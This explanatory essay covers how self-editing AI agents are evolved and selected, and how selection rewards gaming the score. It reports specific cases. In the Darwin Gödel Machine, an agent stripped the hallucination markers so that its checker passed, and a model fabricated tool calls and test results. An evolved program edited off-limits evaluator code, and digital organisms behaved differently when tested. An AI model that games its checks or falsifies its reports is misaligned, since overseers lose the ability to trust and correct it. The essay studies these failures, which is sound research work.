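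Fu and colleagues score each program against all versions from all rounds, so early and late versions can be compared. Six agents over four rounds give 24 versions. Another round would add opponents and could change the scores of older programs.

Over four rounds, five of the six agents in the main comparison improved at poker. At chess, five got worse and the sixth stayed at zero. Fu and colleagues extended the Gomoku tournament and one of the efficiency tasks to seven rounds. Most of the improvement came before the fourth round; after that, the ranking settled and most agents stopped improving. They attribute this to the limited reasoning of the underlying models. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the plateau may come later, or not at all, with other models. The main experiments also ran each tournament only once.

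The lack of selection may also have held the agents back. In Gomoku, five of six agents wrote a weaker program in the second round than in the first, even though they had seen the logs and their rivals' code. One agent's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. CATArena entered the weaker programs anyway, whereas a selection step would have kept the better of each agent's two versions.

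## Copying and editing agents built on language models

Other recent systems add the selection step that CATArena lacks. They have a language model rewrite an agent, then test the new version and use the scores to choose which versions to rewrite next.

The language model is usually *frozen*, meaning its weights never change. Selection acts on the *harness*, which consists of the prompts, tools and code that make the model an agent. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $A = (M, H)$, where $M$ is the model and $H$ the harness. A program copies such an agent by copying a folder of files, and the child inherits only what is in that folder. If the parent discovered during a task that it should read long files in pieces, the child inherits that lesson only if it was added to a prompt or a tool. All agents in the population also share one model, with the same knowledge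 and the same weaknesses, so selection can only find better ways of using it.

Random changes to a program's text would nearly always break it, so a language model writes the changes, usually after reading records of the parent's mistakes. This variation is directed, because the changes are intended as improvements. Godfrey-Smith pointed out that selection can still operate on directed variation but explains less of the improvement.

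### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to agents that write software. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

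They started with one simple agent. It had a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. *Choose a parent.* The program draws an agent from the archive, which holds the starting agent and its working descendants.
2. *Diagnose.* A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a feature request.
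3. *Edit.* The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is the child.
4. *Test.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. If it solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. *Archive.* The program keeps every child that can still edit code, whatever its score, and discards the rest.

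In step 1, the program gives each agent $i$ a weight:

$w_i = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1+n_i}$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks that the agent solved, and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Children | Weight | Chance of being chosen |
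|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25.5% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 68.5% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6.0% |

B is the most likely parent because it has no children yet. If no agent had any children, A would be the most likely parent, with a 61 percent chance. C is unlikely to become a parent, but its chance never falls to zero.

Although the edits were directed, many did serious damage. Only 41 of the 80 children in the main experiment could still edit code.

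### What 80 rounds produced

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem by changing the project's code so that hidden tests pass. On a sample of 200 problems, the starting agent solved 20.0 percent, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0 percent. The best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's team had checked solved 51.0 percent of the same problems. The sample came from only three projects, and about three quarters of it was from the web framework Django.

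An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. These flaws affected the starting agent as well as its descendants, so they cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the improvement.

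Zhang and colleagues also ran the method on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the exercises. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 exercises used for selection, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, so the winner's lower score on the full benchmark looks like another case of the winner's curse.

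The harness accumulated ordinary engineering improvements. One descendant could view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another checked its own work and started again if it had changed nothing or only the test files, making at most three attempts. Later versions produced several solutions and had a language model pick the best.

To find out whether these changes were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues tested the evolved harnesses with other models and on the other benchmark.

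| Harness evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
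| Polyglot, with o3-mini | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The harness evolved on SWE-bench helped in every test. The harness evolved on Polyglot more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised the Claude models' scores by little more than one point, so it may mostly have corrected difficulties that o3-mini had with the original tools. Wang and colleagues later tested 16 evolved agents based on a newer model, GPT-5.4. Eleven had a higher average success rate than their starting agent on the benchmark used to evolve them, but only seven did on a different benchmark.

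A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Much of the money went on testing, since testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks cost about $5.

### Why an archive can beat discarding losers

Zhang and colleagues compared the full method with three altered versions. In one, the starting agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved. Another always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent. The third had no archive and always edited the latest working version, even if it was worse than its parent.

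| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but it also lacked any selection by score. A better test of keeping weaker agents as possible parents is to compare the full method with the version that always edits the highest scorer. The full method scored 10.3 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot, where 8 points is only four exercises. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its result there seems stable, but Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the altered versions. All versions ran for the same number of rounds, but on SWE-bench the full method cost more than twice as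 much as the version without an archive or the one with a fixed editor.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from agents that scored lower than their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A program that deleted every child scoring below its parent would have ended this lineage at round 4.

Such a dip may occur because an edit does harm at first but makes a later improvement possible, for instance when a new tool needs another correction before it works well. Or the child may have been unlucky, since a score on 60 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points. An archive helps in both cases, and the experiment doesn't show which occurred.

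Wang and colleagues found further evidence against discarding agents too readily. They replayed the decisions about which agents to keep in 16 recorded sets. The original rules, which mostly admitted any agent that completed its tests, kept the best agent in 15 sets. A stricter rule, which required a higher average score and few losses on individual tasks, kept it in only six. The lenient rules also kept more agents, so a program using them still has to find the good ones. The main burden is testing the children of parents whose descendants don't improve, since storing a harness takes almost no resources.

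### GEPA selects by individual tasks

An agent with a low average score may be the only one that can solve a particular kind of task, and its method could be useful to the others. GEPA, which evolves the prompts of an AI system, therefore compares candidates task by task.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes how GEPA makes new candidates. A language model reads the complete records of a parent's attempts at a small batch of training tasks, including the feedback on each task, and rewrites a prompt. If the new version beats its parent on the batch, it attempts all the validation tasks and joins the pool of candidates.

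To choose parents, *GEPA* (2025) keeps only candidates that have the best score on at least one task, and removes those that another candidate makes redundant. Suppose three prompts have attempted four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | solved | solved | solved | failed | 75% |
| Q | failed | failed | failed | solved | 25% |
| R | solved | solved | failed | failed | 50% |

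Truncation selection with two places would keep P and R. GEPA excludes R as a parent because P solves every task that R solves. P then leads on three tasks and Q on one, so P becomes the parent with probability 3/4 and Q with probability 1/4. *AdaGEPA* (2026) notes that R stays in the pool even though it can't be chosen at this point. When the search ends, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average.

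An agent's average success rate can rise even when it stops solving some tasks. Wang and colleagues gave each agent eight attempts at every task. All 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that their starting agent had never solved, but failed every attempt at some that it had solved. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points although it lost the ability to solve ten tasks. GEPA's method of choosing parents can keep specialists available, but it depends on the results for single tasks, so one lucky success can make a poor candidate look like a specialist.

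### HyperAgents can edit the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite their own code, but they can't change the instructions that o1 follows when it looks for improvements. Zhang and colleagues wrote these instructions specifically for coding. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes such instructions editable too. Each agent is a single program containing a *task agent*, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which edits both the task agent and itself. A child can therefore inherit a better way of making improvements as well as a better way of doing the task.

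This should matter most outside programming. An agent that gets better at fixing software may also get better at editing its own code, but there is less reason to expect the same improvement from an agent that gets better at mathematics.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for mathematical proofs. Its agents write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The program chooses parents much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, by dividing an agent's score by one plus its number of children. It also replaces problems that all the agents can solve, and the replacements get harder once the best agent has mastered a level.

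The starting agent solved 12.7 percent of 244 unseen problems. After evolution, the best agent tested from the run with changing selection problems solved 45.1 percent, and the best from the run with fixed selection problems solved 32.0 percent. The comparison slightly favours the run with changing problems, because the researchers tested eight evolved agents from it and only two from the other. This is unlikely to account for the 13-point gap, but there was only one run of each kind.

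### Is the best performer the best parent?

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving its own code. One result supports this assumption: 41 of 80 children could still edit code when the evolved agents made the edits, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent made all of them. But an agent can score well because of a change that is hard to build on.

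The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) judges an agent by its descendants. Suppose agent X solves 50 percent of tasks and its two children solve 38 and 41 percent, while agent Y solves 42 percent and its children solve 51 and 54 percent. X outperforms Y, but Y and its children average 49 percent, compared with 43 percent for X and its children. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine combines results from an agent's whole *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the results so far, and it tends to expand the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another chance. The method is limited in practice because an agent without children can be judged only by its own score.

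Wang and colleagues directly tested how well agents serve as parents. They used two benchmarks, one of customer-service tasks at a bank and one of command-line tasks, and ran each with two harnesses, MiniSWE and OpenAI's Codex. The methods could edit MiniSWE's source code but only the outer parts of Codex, such as prompts and skills. Each pairing of benchmark and harness had a pool of four evolved agents. Every agent produced three children by the same procedure, and the researchers measured how much better the children did than their parent on new tasks.

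The highest-scoring parent did not have the largest average gain in any of the four pools. In one pool, even the best parent by that measure had children that scored 2.0 points lower than it did. The parent-choice rules of HyperAgents, GEPA and a third method, A-Evolve, gave the best parent an average chance of 17.5 or 8.8 percent on the banking tasks and 59.5 or 55.7 percent on the command-line tasks, compared with 25 percent for a random choice.

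This is weaker evidence against copying winners than it may seem. If scores had nothing to do with being a good parent, the top scorer would miss first place in all four pools about a third of the time. The measure is also biased against high scorers, since a parent's lucky score makes its children's gains look smaller. Engineers usually want the best child rather than the largest gain, and a strong parent whose children improve only slightly may still produce the best agent.

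The study also compared complete runs of several methods. The table shows the change in average success rate from the starting agent to the final agent, in percentage points. The AHE method writes detailed reports on each failure before it edits the agent.

| Method | Parent choice | Banking, MiniSWE | Banking, Codex | Command line, MiniSWE | Command line, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE | Newest version | +5.4 | +5.9 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
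| HyperAgents | High score, few children | +5.2 | +6.6 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| GEPA | Best on some task | +0.8 | −0.8 | +2.7 | −1.8 |
| A-Evolve | Highest score | −1.2 | −2.2 | +2.1 | −2.0 |

A-Evolve always edits the highest-scoring agent and accepts only improvements, and it seems to have stopped improving early. In every setting, its final agent came from one of the first four of 20 generations. It compared agents on only about 20 tasks, so a lucky early score would have been hard to beat. AHE did well without using scores to choose which agent to edit, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress when it always edited the latest version. AHE's better reports and newer model may explain the difference.

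Wang and colleagues then improved A-Evolve and called the result AGE. It still chooses the highest scorer, and it breaks ties in favor of the agent with fewer lost tasks. The larger changes were in how it diagnoses failures and writes edits. AGE gained 6.6, 7.9, 5.9 and 3.5 points in the four settings, more than any other method in each. So a program can do well by always editing the best performer if the proposed edits are good enough. However, the researchers designed AGE after studying the other methods on the same benchmarks, and each method ran only once per setting.

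Other recent work also tries to improve the edits. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how agents from different lineages handled the same task and uses the differences to guide the next change. The Group-Evolving Agents system improves agents in groups, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes as crossover between branches of the family tree. An edit can then combine ideas from several agents, which copying a single parent can't do.

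### An agent that changes its own selection rule

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't alter the rule that chooses parents, but the single agent in *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can. It manages a population of programs for solving a given problem, rather than a population of agents. At the start, it favours high-scoring programs as parents and keeps the highest scorers. Between batches of new programs, it can rewrite the rules for choosing parents and survivors, as well as its own tools, memory and instructions. It cannot change the official score or the limit of 100 new programs.

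On a programming contest problem about stacked boxes, Organon found that redesigning a program had produced large improvements only when the parent program was smaller than about 27 kilobytes. Its survival rule had been deleting these compact programs because longer ones scored higher. The agent changed the rules to take size into account and to protect the best compact program. The final program scored 3,451, compared with 2,083 for the best of three other search methods.

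On another contest problem, Organon wrote a survival rule backwards and kept the five weakest programs. It later noticed and corrected the error. The eventual winner descended from one of the removed programs, which was still on record.

Organon had the highest score on all ten contest problems, and its average was 20.5 percent above that of the next-best method. On two geometry problems, it did worse than some of the other methods. All methods used the same language model and could try up to 100 programs, but the comparison did not control for total computation. Organon's extra work on diagnosis may therefore have given it an advantage.

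It is also unclear how much the new selection rules helped, because Organon changed many other things at the same time. On 14 of the 21 problems in the study, at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four programs, so most of the improvement would probably have come after it anyway. Ahmed and colleagues did not switch off individual revisions to measure their effects, and leave that to future work.

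## Winning by exploiting the measure

Organon could rewrite its selection rules but not the official score. Even with a protected score, selection can fail to produce what the engineer wants, because the score is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical proxy from reinforcement learning. To win the computer game NetHack, a player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return it to the surface. Agents almost never win, so they would learn nothing if they were rewarded only for winning. Researchers usually reward them instead for scoring points, which a player earns by killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there.

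*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Points are a reasonable measure of progress for people who collect them on the way to the amulet, but they became a bad one once training favoured any behaviour that earned points. Researchers call exploiting a measure in this way *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

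### Noise, poor proxies and tampering

A score can mislead because it is noisy, because it is a poor proxy, or because an agent can tamper with it. Suppose an engineer tests each candidate sorting program on five random lists of numbers. A program that sorts 80 percent of lists correctly will pass all five tests about a third of the time, so the score is noisy. Using more lists reduces the noise. With 50 lists, the same program would have only about one chance in 70,000 of passing every test.

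More testing doesn't help if the score is a poor proxy for the intended goal. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from GenProg, an algorithm that repairs faulty programs by mutating them and copying the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so this version would pass any number of these tests.

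In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One program had tampered with the test by deleting the files when it ran. Without them, the fitness function gave every program full marks, so selection could no longer favor better programs. The comparison was a sensible proxy, but a program could disable it.

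When a program wins by luck, its copies don't inherit that luck, so their scores tend to fall on the next test. Copies of a program that exploits the test by returning an empty list do the same and score just as well. Retesting the winner therefore exposes luck but makes an exploit look more convincing.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Selection acts only on the score, so it favours any variant that scores higher, whether the variant is more skilled or merely benefits from a fault in the test. This can happen without any agent intending to cheat.

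A program can exploit the measure through an ordinary programming mistake. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs to manage the intermediate results that a language model stores for the text it has read. These results take up a lot of memory, so the programs had to choose which ones to keep within a fixed budget. Two of four early runs reported a score of 95.6, exactly the same as without any deletion. Their programs lacked the line that cuts the list of results down to the budget, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. The mistake raised the score, so selection favoured it.

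A large search is likely to find even rare loopholes. Suppose one mutation in 1,000 exploits a fault in the test. An engineer who inspects ten random mutants will find no exploit 99 percent of the time, but a run that tests 10,000 is almost certain to include one. If the exploit gives the highest score, its copies can soon take over the population. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search nearly meaningless.

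When a language model writes the mutations, finding loopholes may depend less on chance, because the model can read code. If it can also read the test, it can write a change that exploits the test's weaknesses. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used Google DeepMind's program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user reported a program that had defined its own list type with a different meaning of "length", which a random change of a few symbols would hardly ever produce.

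### Jumpers, a crashing board and a test for fast replicators

The collection by Lehman and colleagues contains 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures built from blocks that could jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the maximum height of a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. But occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

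Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still would score nothing. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before, but they weren't jumping either. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. At the start they kicked off, fell head first and turned over, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

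Relative fitness can also be exploited, because an agent can win through a fault in its opponents. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Evolution favoured networks that opened with such a move because it won many games. The opponents' programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. These wins were therefore no evidence that the network could play tic-tac-toe.

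Charles Ofria was studying how *digital organisms*, small programs that copy themselves, adapt to high mutation rates. An organism could replicate faster by performing certain computing tasks, which earned it more processing speed. It could also become more robust to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

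Replication rates stayed constant at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs but to replicate quickly everywhere else.

This result occurs because the test removes organisms that are fast in it, while the main environment favours fast ones. An organism that is slow in both survives the test, but faster ones outnumber it in the main environment. Only an organism that is slow in the test and fast outside it does well in both, so any mutation that makes behaviour depend on the test's inputs will spread.

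Ofria next gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half of the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test, after which it could replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and deleting, in real time, any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

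This last repair worked because Ofria could directly measure what he wanted to control, in the environment where it mattered. A separate test can only sample behaviour. If members of the population can distinguish the test from normal conditions, or can pass it by chance, deleting those that fail also selects for passing in these ways.

### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents edit their own code, is a more recent case. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the language model behind their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes fabricated tool use when its input was very long. Instead of running a program's tests, for example, it wrote a command and a list of passed tests as ordinary text. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary from one of the groups behind the system, these false results stayed in the agent's records, so it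 later treated its changes as having passed.

Zhang and colleagues ran the machine again with a score for avoiding such hallucinations. Each agent attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, on the reasoning that an agent that hallucinates on one task will probably do so on others. The score for each task had two parts:

- The first part, from 0 to 1, depended on whether the log contained hallucinated tool use.
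- The second part could raise the score from 1 to 2. It counted only if there was no hallucination, and depended on whether the agent had used tools in every call to the model.

An agent's final score was its average over the three tasks, so 2.0 was perfect.

To detect hallucinations automatically, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in text that the model had written itself, the model was imitating a tool call. They instructed the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from the agents while they edited their code.

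The machine found two promising agents in 150 iterations. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use so that the agent could better recognise a hallucination. Later changes tried remedies such as deleting a claimed tool result when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged that node 96 had partly solved the problem without exploiting the score.

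Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code no longer wrote the markers, despite the instruction to leave them alone. The checking function looked for those markers in the model's text, so it reported no hallucinations even though the model could still invent tool results.

The edit looks like routine cleanup. It replaced the markers with a differently structured record of each tool call, which a code comment described as a better format. The experiment doesn't show whether the language model was trying to defeat the check. The change raised the score either way, and a program that copied only the highest scorer would have chosen node 114 over node 96.

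Zhang and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent when the agents could read the checking functions. They don't give counts, so the size of the effect is unknown, but an increase makes sense if the language model uses what it knows about the score when it writes an edit. Hiding the functions didn't prevent all exploits, since node 114 evolved with them hidden. Sakana AI credits the discovery to the machine's record of every change in a lineage, which let the researchers see what node 114 had done when, judging by the score alone, they would have thought the problem was solved.

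### What repairs achieved

Many of these loopholes look like ordinary bugs that a more careful designer would have avoided or fixed, and the record partly supports this. Lehman and colleagues report that in the GenProg experiments, better fitness functions or bans on certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Ofria's third attempt also worked. In both cases the goal was fairly simple, and the researchers could keep closing loopholes until no remaining loophole was easier than the task.

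But each repair closed only the loophole the researchers had just seen. William Punch worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored candidates with a well-tested model of the forces between the atoms. Evolution produced a very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next result broke another physical law, and they then gave up on the collaboration.

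The same happened with the programs that choose which intermediate results to keep. After the researchers made the evaluator check the budget, a later program raised its score by changing code that was supposed to be off limits. The evolution software didn't enforce that restriction, and its standard instructions to the language model didn't mention it. The researchers threw out this program and reported an earlier one.

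Agents trained by reinforcement learning also exploit the measure. Researchers rewarded teams of StarCraft II agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents learned to break the simulator, according to Dharna and colleagues.

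Fixing one fault in a measure can also introduce another. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. After a while, the programs asked whether the function was periodic in a way that sometimes made the model write out the function in its reply. The best programs got this reply as quickly as possible. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leak by limiting the model to "yes" and "no". But the model often answered harder questions incorrectly, so the programs now had to work with noisy information.

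A designer can't reasonably be expected to find every fault. Researchers in Freiburg used evolution strategies to train an agent to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves after which the game stopped advancing and kept awarding points. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. People had played Q\*bert for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

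Checking for known loopholes in advance helps but isn't enough. AlphaEvolve's developers had a language model review each experiment's set-up for common loopholes before evolution started. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that this caught many problems, but new exploits were still common. Dharna and colleagues conclude that researchers should expect most reward functions to have loopholes and keep distrusting a new function even after extensive testing.

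Researchers also have to notice an exploit before they can fix it. A creature that falls over instead of jumping is easy to spot on video, and a score that matches an uncompressed model's is suspicious. But an exploit that raised a coding agent's score by two points would look like normal progress. The published cases may therefore overstate how often researchers find and close loopholes.

### How common are exploits?

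None of these collections can show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published the best. Dharna and colleagues selected 26. The stories prove that exploits happen in many kinds of system, but nobody counted the experiments in which selection produced what the researchers wanted. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying how often researchers are surprised, though this would still miss exploits that nobody noticed.

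Stories also change as they are retold. In *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, an earlier version by Ellefsen and Clune (2015), Ofria's organisms gave wrong answers to the test questions. In the later, fact-checked collection, which Ofria co-wrote, the organisms stopped replicating.

Counting exploits systematically requires an experiment in which researchers can recognise each one. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives language models programming problems with many opportunities to cheat, such as test files that they can edit. It checks for exploits using hidden tests, language-model judges, a check for edited test files and human review. Researchers can therefore compare models under the same conditions. But the designers deliberately left the loopholes open, so a rate measured there would not apply to a selection scheme whose designers had tried to close them.

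## Side effects and traits that are not scored

An agent can also do harm while its score is accurate. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designers reward the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The broken vase is a *side effect*, a consequence of an agent's behaviour that its score does not count.

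In this example, the robot has done its task by putting the box where it should be. Amodei and colleagues contrast this with a cleaning robot that exploits its measure of cleanliness, earning the reward by hiding a mess from its camera instead of cleaning it. A better measure of cleanliness would stop that robot, but even a perfect measure of the box's position would not register what happens to the vase.

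Designers could penalize a robot for breaking vases, but it might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and they can't list every kind of damage in advance. If the score covers only one part of a large environment, damage to the rest doesn't lower it, so an agent can score higher by doing major damage elsewhere for even a tiny advantage at the task. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Some side effects are harmless, though, and a few are welcome. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, concentrates on effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. One of its environments is based on Sokoban, a game in which players can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out.

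Amodei and colleagues mostly discuss a single agent that learns from reward. In a population, no agent has to discover that breaking the vase saves time. If some robots happen to drive through the vase and others go around it, and the score depends on speed, the program will copy the ones that drive through.

### Three fates of an unscored trait

Suppose a program scores coding agents by how many tasks they finish in an hour. Some agents use British spelling in their comments and others use American. This doesn't affect the score, so how common each spelling is changes only by chance. Some agents make a backup before they delete files, which takes a little time, so selection works against this habit. Some agents shut down other users' programs to free the processor, and their descendants spread because they finish tasks sooner.

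An equation by the population geneticist George Price gives the size of these changes. Let $d_i$ be the damage that agent $i$ does and $c_i$ the number of places that it and its copies fill in the next round. If copies behave exactly like their parents, the average damage changes by

$\Delta\bar d = \dfrac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,d)}{\bar c}$

The covariance is positive if agents that leave more copies also tend to do more damage. The average damage in the next round is the average of $c_i d_i$ divided by $\bar c$. Subtracting the old average $\bar d$ gives the change in average damage, which equals the covariance divided by $\bar c$.

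In the five-agent game, the program deleted D and copied C. Suppose the agents also broke some vases:

| Agent | Score | Places in the next round | Vases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The average number of vases broken rises from 1.0 to 1.4. The covariance is 0.4 and the average number of places is 1, so the equation also gives a rise of 0.4. Once copies of C fill all five places, every agent will break three vases.

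Applied to the score instead of the damage, the equation gives the earlier formula for fitness-proportional selection.

Price's full equation has a second term for differences between parents and their copies. This term matters a lot when a program mutates or edits the copies, because a careless edit is more likely to break a useful habit than to create one. If the habit affects the score, selection removes many of the broken copies. Selection doesn't protect an unscored habit in this way, so the habit can decay even if it doesn't lower the score.

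### How much damage a round can add

For truncation selection, the change depends on three quantities:

$\Delta\bar d = I\,r\,s_d$

Here $I$ is the selection intensity, $r$ is the correlation between score and damage, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the damage. If damage rises linearly with the score, parents whose scores average $I$ standard deviations above the mean have damage that averages $I r$ standard deviations above its own mean. Breeders call such a change a *correlated response*, because the unscored trait changes only through its correlation with the score.

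The table shows what happens when the program keeps the top 20 percent of agents, a selection intensity of 1.40. The last column covers agents that do as much damage as the worst tenth of the original population, assuming score and damage both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between score and damage | Change in average damage | Share of agents as damaging as the original worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
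| 0.3 | +0.42 standard deviations | 19% |
| 0 | none | 10% |
| −0.3 | −0.42 standard deviations | 4% |

Leaving damage out of the score does not by itself increase damage. If careful agents also do the task better, selection for the task makes the population more careful. But even a weak positive correlation between task score and damage nearly doubles the share of very damaging agents in a single round, and an engineer could easily miss such a correlation. In a sample of 20 agents, it must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level.

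Testing the agents more thoroughly does not avoid the problem. In the earlier population, true ability had a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability has a correlation of 0.3 with damage, a round with perfect measurement adds 7.0 points of ability and 0.42 standard deviations of damage, while a round with a noisy 10-task test adds 2.1 points and 0.13 standard deviations. The noisy test slows both changes by the same proportion, so each point of real improvement comes with the same amount of damage in both cases.

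The formula gives an average over many possible runs, and a single run can differ greatly from it. Once one agent's copies have taken over, the whole population has whatever unscored traits that agent happened to have, and does as much damage as it did. In a population of 100, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between score and damage is 0.3, the highest scorer's expected damage is about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. With no correlation, its expected damage is average, but in about one run in six its actual damage would be more than one standard deviation above the mean.

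The correlation can also change during a run. A robot that drives through vases beats slower robots that go around them, but a mutant might find an equally fast route around them. Once such mutants are common, speed is no longer correlated with breaking vases. But selection for speed alone doesn't favour these mutants over equally fast robots that break vases, so they might also disappear by chance.

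### Breeding hens by the cage

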